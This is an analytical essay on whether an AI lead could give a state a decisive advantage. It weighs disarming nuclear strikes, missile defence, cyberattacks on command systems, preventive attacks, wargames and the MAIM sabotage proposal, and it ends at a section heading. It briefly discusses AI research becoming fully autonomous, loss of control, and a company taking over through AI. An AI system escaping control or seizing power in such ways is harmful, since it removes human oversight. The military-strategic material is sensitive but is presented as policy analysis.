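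Nothing like this had appeared in public models by October 2026. Anthropic had apparently worked at double speed for a year, but its best public model was level with OpenAI's, most likely because OpenAI sped up too. Much of Anthropic's lead may also have been in models it had not released. Fable 5.2 improved on the earlier trend, but it is only one model.

If both companies speed up in the same way, the leader's advantage can grow even though the time lag stays the same. A follower three months behind still reaches each level three months later, but the leader advances more in that time. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 months, a three-month lag would mean a ratio of 3.2 between leader and follower, instead of 1.8.

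Whether progress will keep accelerating is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would stop this loop, because progress had already doubled without such a shortage slowing it. But computing power could still become the limit later, because experiments need chips. Some methods may also work only in larger models, which take more chips to train. Davidson adds that part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error.

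Both sides of this argument depend on chips. If research slows when chips run short, the leader's advantage in AI researchers will matter less than its supply of computing power. If AI can do most of the research, the number of AI researchers will depend on how many chips there are to run them. The American companies can all buy chips on a very large scale and copy each other quickly, so none of them is likely to pull far ahead through compounding alone. That is a more serious possibility between the United States and China, because the United States has about seven times as much computing power and is trying to keep China from getting more.

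## Could a lead in AI be decisive?

A leader with better models and more chips would still have to turn them into power over rivals that try to resist.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to Bostrom, who defined it as the ability to create a "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-maker. Such an advantage is most plausible if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within weeks, because rivals would have no time to catch up.

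In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991, even against a nuclear power. He thinks a billion superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. In the Gulf War, the coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's and defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

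*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many disputes but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

Fearon, whose theory explains why a declining state might attack, thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely (in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He argues that a lead in AI could be decisive only if AI removed this kind of protection, which it probably can't.

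### A disarming nuclear strike

An attacker would have to find and destroy a rival's submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers at almost the same time, before the rival could use them. AI could help most with finding them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that software could help locate submarines by combining sonar, readings of the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar images of the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. They said it could also search satellite images for missile trucks far faster than human analysts can.

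Submarines are very hard to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests adding satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which might detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because the satellites would detect it only occasionally. Someone would have to design, build and launch this equipment, connect it to the weapons, and train people to use it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar network in 2028.

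The rival would respond in the meantime, often cheaply. It could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about their submarines being detected at sea could move them to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. AI would also help the rival hide its forces. According to the Modern War Institute, underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and software could insert false images into a satellite feed.

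Rivals do not always respond in time. Winter-Levy points out that at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

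### The arithmetic of destroying everything

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker can destroy each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or only about 37 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |
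| 0.9999 | 99% | 0.01 |

The multiplication is valid only if the launchers fail independently. A compromised command network would break this assumption, because it could keep every launcher from receiving the order to fire. Suppose the attacker has an even chance of disabling the network for long enough to prevent a launch, and otherwise destroys each launcher independently with probability 0.95. Overall, it stops any given launcher 97.5 percent of the time. If all these failures were independent, it would stop all 100 launchers only about 8 percent of the time, but because they are linked, it does so about half the time.

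Linked failures can also hurt the attacker. If a type of decoy fools the software that identifies launchers, it will probably work everywhere, and dozens of launchers might survive instead of one or two.

Fearon reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that any computer could combine the sensor data well enough. The software has to work out which readings come from the same object. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the readings, and every decoy adds more. Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that the full problem is intractable, however good the computer is. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. A computer can often find a good approximate answer to a problem it can't solve exactly, but an approximate answer is much less useful to an attacker who has to find every submarine.

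Fearon's objection about testing seems stronger to me than the one about computation, since it holds even if the software works.

 

Nobody can rehearse a real attack on another country's submarines, trucks and silos. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and a leader would have no test results to check the AI's estimate of success against. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and risk American cities on it.

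How much certainty an attacker needs is disputed. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is of little use, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026) summarises Winter-Levy and Lalwani's position as closer to the academics' view, in that most leaders would not gamble even on a strike that was 95 percent effective. If the two are wrong about this, AI could change the balance well before it made a perfect strike possible.

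### Near-perfect missile defence

Missile defence would let an attacker tolerate some failures. Suppose the attacker destroys each of the 100 launchers with probability 0.99, each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and interceptors stop 90 percent of those warheads. The interceptors raise the chance that no warhead gets through from 37 to 90 percent. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Even if interceptors stopped each one with probability 0.99, the chance of stopping all 200 would be only about 13 percent.

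AI could predict missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors, but the hardware would still take years to build. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one.

Firing missiles has always been cheaper than intercepting them. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. He thinks AI could cut the leader's costs tenfold or more by the mid-2030s, because so much aerospace work is design, paperwork and management. If an interceptor cost $100,000, the defender could afford more interceptors than its rival could afford missiles.

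Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At two rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of producing the hardware would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects some of that reduction, since many components are expensive mainly because of testing and design.

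Decoys can also remove the defender's cost advantage. If a rival adds ten decoys at $10,000 each to its $1 million missile, it spends $1.1 million. A defender that can't tell them apart needs 11 interceptors, which also cost $1.1 million even at the lower price of $100,000 each. Better software for recognising decoys could therefore matter as much as cheaper interceptors.

A rival could also avoid the defences. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, small nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's cities, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing partly because of American missile defences. These alternatives make a perfect shield less valuable, but some would make the world more dangerous. For example, a bomb hidden in a foreign city is hard to guard and could easily be misinterpreted.

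### Cyberattack on command systems

An attacker might block the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and the hardest to assess. Hacking needs no new factories or satellites, so a country could use a sudden improvement in AI much sooner this way than through the other military routes.

An attacker would still have to get into the rival's nuclear command network, learn how it works, stay there undetected and strike at the right moment. OpenAI's latest models have broken into the British government's hardest simulated network, but nobody was defending it. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and operators keep important parts disconnected from outside networks. The attacker could practise only on a model of the target, which might leave out something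 important. A rival that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

A successful attack might only delay retaliation. The delay could be enough if other forces used it to destroy mobile launchers, which is why linked failures matter. But some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leadership were destroyed.

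More countries might adopt such measures if they feared AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not delay it. They warn that this and automatic launch systems would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Countries could therefore preserve deterrence against AI and still be in more danger than before.

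### Explosive economic growth

If AI and robots could do most work, a country could expand its workforce by building more of them. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. Suppose the leader and its rival started with economies of the same size, and the leader's grew by 30 percent a year while the rival's grew by 3 percent. After a decade, the leader's economy would be about ten times as large.

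Such growth requires power stations, mines, chip factories and robots, and people have to agree on where to put them and who benefits. Fearon thinks many predictions go wrong on this point. A brilliant design for a drone swarm is of little use until factories can make it and an army has reorganised to use it, which takes thousands of decisions by people with different interests. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise argues that a state would have to apply AGI to useful tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this may sometimes not be feasible.

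Rivals would see the new factories and could copy them, restrict the leader's supplies or form alliances. If they had nuclear weapons, they could also refuse the leader's demands. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea have had little success in coercing North Korea, even though their combined economy is about 1,000 times as large. Much greater wealth could still help indirectly, by paying for satellites and interceptors that no country can afford now.

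A company would need extraordinary growth to gain a decisive lead through growth alone. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest share of the world's output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. A company with a budget of $100 billion would need a 100-fold rise to reach the same share. Christiano thought that a government would be more likely to seize such a company's assets than the company would be to take over by force. He was more worried about a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research quickly became the world's most important resource, a company with a tiny share of today's wealth could end up holding most of what was valuable.

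### Political manipulation

A state might try to control a rival's politics instead of its territory. AI could write persuasive messages for each citizen, imitate trusted people and find material for blackmailing officials. The state would then have to reach enough people, change their minds before the rival noticed, and turn their new opinions into decisions that the rival's government carried out.

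Fearon accepts that an AI able to make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted would have almost godlike power, but he considers such an AI fanciful. He expects more of the division and distrust that social media has already produced. A government could respond by blocking foreign platforms or by requiring officials to confirm important orders in person. Neither measure would help much against propaganda that its own citizens chose to spread.

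Dividing a rival would weaken it without giving the attacker control. It could also leave nuclear weapons in the hands of a frightened and unstable government. Attempts to coerce nuclear powers through sanctions, hacking or information campaigns have an extremely mixed record, according to Winter-Levy.

### Can anyone say what a superintelligence could not do?

All these objections depend on human ideas about what is possible. A superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "unknown unknown". For example, people in 1900 could not have listed all the ways to destroy a city that existed by 1945.

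Fearon compares this argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, there is no way to prepare for it. Racing to build it first would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only sensible policy would be to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary.

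He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. If a general chose a route by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence could not predict the route before the order went out. It also could not forecast events that depend on vast numbers of small, unmeasurable interactions. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms eventually grows large enough to make prediction impossible.

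An AI could still do a great deal within these limits. Choosing a missile truck's route by coin toss makes the route unpredictable, but a satellite can still show where the truck went. A comment on the LessWrong version of the AI Impacts post describes a hypothetical AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people who each think 100 times faster than a human. Such an AI would be far more capable than any existing country, though not omniscient.

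Fearon's answer works better as an argument about an attacker's confidence than as a proof that a decisive advantage is impossible. It requires only that the attacker could not be sure a disarming strike would succeed, not that the strike would fail. This doubt protects a rival only as long as the attacker is cautious. Fearon also admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he thinks the world would then have even bigger problems.

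### Nuclear powers and everyone else

The Gulf War is good evidence of what better technology can do to a country without nuclear weapons. Because Iraq had none, the coalition could destroy the Iraqi army without risking its own cities. We can infer little from the war about whether the coalition could have done the same to the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so even an advantage over them alone would be enormous. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects AI to have similar effects. But he suspects AI would favour defenders overall, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

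Nuclear weapons also protect some interests much better than others. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. It probably could not threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so the side with better conventional forces would usually win there. They think an AI superpower might fight more wars of this kind, but that this would not necessarily make all-out nuclear war much more likely.

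Winning a war may not bring political control, either. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology and still failed to impose the government it wanted.

### Temporary and lasting advantages

Pimpale proposes testing whether an advantage is decisive by asking whether the leader could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and whether it would plausibly be willing to. A country that had six months in which it could disarm its rival would fail this test if it did nothing and the rival then built quieter submarines.

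Winter-Levy compares how fast a country turns progress in AI into a military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the rivals are slower, a window of vulnerability opens. He adds that rivals might not be able to see a sudden improvement in software for analysing existing intelligence, but would have plenty of warning if a country filled the ocean with sensors.

The advantages a leader could gain fastest may also be the easiest to lose. Hacking tools and better image analysis could be ready within weeks, but a patch or a new decoy could defeat them. Satellites, interceptors and factories would last longer but take years to build. A rival three months behind in AI could start designing its own satellites three months after the leader does, long before the leader has finished. A lead of a few months would therefore have to grow before these slower projects could make it decisive. The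 Modern War Institute expects leads in the contest between hiding and finding weapons to be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

### What leaders believe

A government's mistaken belief in a rival's advantage can be dangerous. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that AGI's effect on stability depends less on when it arrives or what it does than on what leaders expect of it. A government that wrongly believed its rival would soon be able to disarm it might attack the rival's AI projects. It might also build more warheads or prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, and Pimpale expects such reactions well before anyone has finished the satellites and interceptors.

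In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe an all-out AI race as driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. But he notes that the American government has less influence over these expectations than companies and individuals who have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

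## Would states attack over a lead in AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) argue that war over advanced AI is unlikely in absolute terms. They examine why a government might attack because it expects AGI to turn the balance of power against it. In their framework, the decision depends on how the government expects the balance to shift, whether an attack could prevent the shift, what it would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is coming anyway. A rival that would only make excessive demands once it is stronger also counts as a source of conflict.

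Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the main warning from a later version of the paper. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

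Two cases from the nuclear record show how the four variables work, and how the AI case compares.

| | Israel and Iraq, 1981 | United States and China, 1964 | United States and China, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift | Israel's prime minister thought his country would not survive it | Officials thought a small Chinese arsenal would change little | Disputed, from slight to total |
| Could an attack prevent it? | Iraq depended on one reactor | An attack would probably only cause a delay | Data centres are easy to find, but research and copies of models are not |
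| Cost of attacking | Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran | China had no nuclear weapons but had a very large army | Both countries have nuclear weapons |
| Is conflict coming anyway? | Iraq had joined earlier wars against Israel | The two countries had fought in Korea | Taiwan could cause a war with or without AI |
| Result | Israel attacked | The United States did not attack | Unknown |

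An attack over AI would do far more harm than in either of the earlier cases, which is the simplest reason to think that war is unlikely. But the expected shift in power could resemble either one, depending on what leaders believe about AI. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma in convincing a government that AI will be enormously powerful, because this helps it prepare but may also make it more willing to attack.

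### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks rather than preventive war. The change matters because a government might carry out a cyberattack that neither side would call a war.

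The four variables suggest why a monopolist might be the more likely attacker. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, because nobody has built AGI yet or can be sure what it would do. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what it would lose if a rival caught up. It might also use its AGI to find targets, break into networks and defend itself, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and reduce its own losses.

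The nuclear record gives this finding some support. Ten times since 1945, a government has had to decide whether to attack a rival over its nuclear programme, and in nine of those cases it had already built or tested a nuclear explosive. The exception, Egypt in 1967, did not attack. Israel took part in all three attacks, and it is widely believed to have had the only nuclear weapons in its region each time. But states with nuclear weapons also tend to have the strongest air forces, so they may have attacked because they were the ones able to.

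The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly. That is the closest parallel to an AGI monopoly, and it suggests that a state might not attack to preserve a lead in AI. A government with AGI might have a larger advantage, but it might also have much less time to use it. If its lead lasted only a few months, as most measured leads in AI do now, the monopoly could end before the government had used AGI to build weapons it trusted to work against a nuclear power.

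The stakes are also higher for the state that is behind. A monopolist that lets its rival catch up loses its dominance but remains roughly equal to its rival, while a state that lets its rival reach a decisive advantage may lose its ability to defend itself at all. A government will usually accept more risk to avoid the second loss, so the state that is behind seems to have the stronger motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash could still be right that the monopolist is more likely to attack, since it has better information and means.

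### If the advantage really would be decisive

Some Americans argue that the United States should race to build superintelligence because the first country to have it will dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not dispute that premise, but they point out that if it is true, and if other governments are rational and know it, those governments have good reason to attack the American project before it succeeds.

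In their view, an American project could avoid this danger in only three ways. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or rivals might expect to win the race, in which case the race is close and the United States could lose.

An attack on a nuclear power could of course end in the destruction of the attacker. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might still gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons, and both sides would want to stop before their cities were at risk. The attacker would need only to do enough damage to remove the American lead. (They call such an attack preemptive, but its motive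 would be preventive.)

Today's leads in AI are short enough that a small setback might erase one. If a country was three months ahead and an attack set it back by four, it would be a month behind. This makes a limited attack look more useful, but the benefit could disappear quickly, because the country that lost its lead would have the same motive to attack in return, along with an obvious grievance.

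Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it increased military power very rapidly and could undermine nuclear deterrence. If power grew gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep up. Katzke and Futerman's prediction of war depends on these conditions, so Fearon's objections to a disarming strike also apply to that prediction, except where leaders wrongly believe in a decisive advantage.

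They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, a race between both countries at 3, and being left behind at 0. Winning alone is worth 12 if it keeps control of its superintelligence and 0 if it loses control. If it has an even chance of keeping control, winning alone is worth 6 on average, so it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 43 percent likely to do the same. But if it is more than about 83 percent sure of keeping control, winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and it should race whatever its rival does. A government that is too confident in its own engineers may therefore race even if it trusts its rival to hold back.

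*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives more weight to the reasons states might not attack. Leaders have never dealt with superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless, such as training software.

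Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it. A government might also misjudge its chances, since AI is harder to count than missiles, and a state could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

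The comparison with Cuba gives only limited support to the idea that a state would attack over a lead in AI. President Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war, but he chose a blockade over an attack, and he could watch the Soviet Union remove the missiles. A government worried about a rival's AI might also try something like a blockade, such as cutting off the rival's supply of chips. But confirming that the danger was over would be much harder, because the rival could keep copies of its models and everything its researchers had learned.

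The estimates of Burdette and Demelash and the warnings of Katzke and Futerman can both be right, because the risk of attack could be low on average but rise quickly if a rival's AI began to improve very fast. Suppose a government will attack only if it believes that superintelligence is close, that it would be decisive, that an attack would stop it, and that the war would stay limited. If each belief has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is about 6 percent. If a rival's AI then improves so quickly that nobody can doubt the first two, the chance rises to 25 percent. These numbers are only illustrations.

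### What players did in simulated crises

Since nobody has faced such a decision, some researchers have asked people to play one out. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible AI futures, typically four teams represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has been growing over time.

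That is an attack to prevent a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash think is the less likely kind. But the players may have been unusually ready to believe in transformative AI, because the game is about it. A real president might hear the same warning from one adviser while most of the others doubted it.

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises are closer to a real government meeting, because RAND modelled them on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Girven, writing for the RAND team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, among them Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all players. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run must have had about 13 players.

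*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a threshold that it said amounted to AGI and wanted the government's help.

Players mostly discussed how to develop AI faster and how to establish the facts. They often recommended investing and relaxing energy regulations, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. None of the key takeaways mentions a military strike.

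The players disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about AI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and would have bypassed the government's usual procedures to get it. This belief also affected how seriously players considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

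This result fits Burdette and Demelash's view that expectations about AI matter most. But it is weak evidence of how China would respond, because the players were all advising an American president. An American company might also already have had AGI, so the players had less reason to feel desperate than a government that was behind would have.

Such games are a poor way to predict how often states would attack. If six independent groups all decide against an attack, the true chance that a group would choose one could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also warns that players' backgrounds affect the results in ways that are hard to control for, and that games give players a strong bias toward action. Players have set aside time to manage a crisis and do not want to spend it waiting, and their mistakes have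 no real consequences. Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness".

The games are more useful for learning what people argue about. Officials in a real crisis would probably also ask whether a company's claim to have AGI was true and have too little time to find out.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think governments should plan for these attacks, in the hope of making the worst ones unnecessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project it saw as a bid for dominance. If every government expected such sabotage, none would have much to gain from such a bid.

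MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM threatens to act before its rival finishes building an advanced AI system. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics by arguing that, because of this difference, the conditions for nuclear deterrence, such as a secure second strike, are the wrong test for MAIM.

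MAIM depends on an escalation ladder, in which a state would begin with espionage, move on to covert interference and cyberattacks, and consider physical attacks on data centres only if these failed. Each step would show the rival that its actions were causing alarm and that worse could follow. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss which kinds of AI work they would not tolerate, let each other verify what they are doing, and avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid.

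The plan works only if states can see a dangerous project early enough, can disrupt it, and the rival believes that they would. The disruption must also not start the war it was meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that states could disrupt a rival's AI project. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. They say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it needed for the race.

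*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a temporary arrangement, meant to last some years and prevent a destabilising bid for AI dominance until states can agree on something easier to verify.

In September 2025, MAIM's proponents likened it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less encouraging now. The bombing that June made the programme harder to observe and did not settle the dispute, which led to a larger attack the next February. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, unlike China and Russia.

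### Where is the line?

Critics object that MAIM has no clear threshold. A Soviet missile in Cuba was either there or not, but AI improves a little with each model, so nobody can say exactly when it becomes intolerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a threshold, an *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems rather than by people with AI's help. They think it is the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No rival has taken down the power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be.

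The example shows that vague threats can deter, but a blackout across a continent is much more obvious than a change in how a company does its research. METR already thinks that AI probably accounts for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. A company could let AI do more of the work each month until people were only approving its decisions, and then only reading summaries of them. Its own managers might disagree about when research had become fully autonomous. A foreign government would have to guess, at a time when a wrong answer could start a war.

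There might also be very little time to act after a rival crossed the line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that if the threshold proved too late, better monitoring would let states agree on an earlier one. Suppose a government needs two months to notice a recursion and another month to act. It would have nine months to spare if the recursion took a year, but a two-week recursion would be over before the government noticed it. An earlier threshold would give states more time, but it would also cover more ordinary research, so states would have more reasons to sabotage each other.

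### Seeing inside a rival's project

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that states can see too little of each other's AI work, and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry about premature attacks based on bad intelligence.

Satellites ended fears of a missile gap because they could identify missile sites. They would be less useful for judging a lead in AI, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look exactly like one answering customers' questions.

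Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival makes a bid in one year out of 20. Spies recognise a real bid 90 percent of the time, but in 10 percent of the other years they mistake ordinary research for one. Over 1,000 years, they would give 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of the warnings would be wrong, and a government that acted on all of them would mostly sabotage harmless projects.

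Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor observation makes conflict more likely, but they say the problem comes from building advanced AI, not from MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would spy and sabotage even without MAIM, which would at least give them reasons to be open with each other. They suggest checking where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

This reply is only partly convincing. Governments would lack information even without MAIM, but a policy on when to sabotage each other makes them more likely to act despite that. Whether MAIM helps depends on whether inspections or threats come first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to come first, because they think states will not hurry to accept inspections without strong pressure. False alarms would be most common in that period, before inspections begin.

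Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about observation. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy, and they say verification has historically worked best in such conditions. Their description would fit a secret government programme well, but it doesn't fit the companies that lead the field now, because they sell public versions of the same models they use for research.

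Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues think the confusing period before AGI is itself dangerous. In one chapter, Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable because it would bring clarity sooner. That might be true if AGI proved less powerful than people feared, but if it proved decisive, clarity would remove the doubts that had held an attacker back.

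### Would sabotage work?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, doubt that sabotage would be as reliable as nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation is terrible and nearly certain, while a cyberattack may do nothing and an attack on one data centre may leave others running. Abecassis adds that sabotage would not hurt a determined state enough to stop it from racing.

Rehman and colleagues go further, arguing that a state may as well continue its project even if a rival might sabotage it, because the state would lose the project just the same by giving it up.

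A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, that giving up is worth nothing, and that its rival has a 90 percent chance of stopping the project. Continuing offers a 10 percent chance of winning, which is worth 1. The threat deters the state only if sabotage also does it further harm of more than about 1.1. If sabotage has only an even chance of success, this further harm has to exceed 10, the value of winning.

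Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals concentrated their threats on the riskiest ones. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, other governments would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps".

The further harm in the calculation would have to come from those next steps. A state that can tolerate losing a few data centres will stop only if it fears something worse, most obviously war. MAIM may therefore deter a determined state, but it would do so through the danger of war, which it is supposed to reduce. The lower steps might be enough to deter a state that is only half committed to the race.

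Sabotage is also hard to use as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters by itself. This is reasonable if the only aim is to slow the project down, but they also want the early steps to show the rival that it has gone too far. The rival can't learn this from a failed training run that its engineers blame on faulty equipment. A state that wants its rival to understand the warning has to admit to the sabotage, at least privately, which makes retaliation more likely.

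### The pressure to strike early

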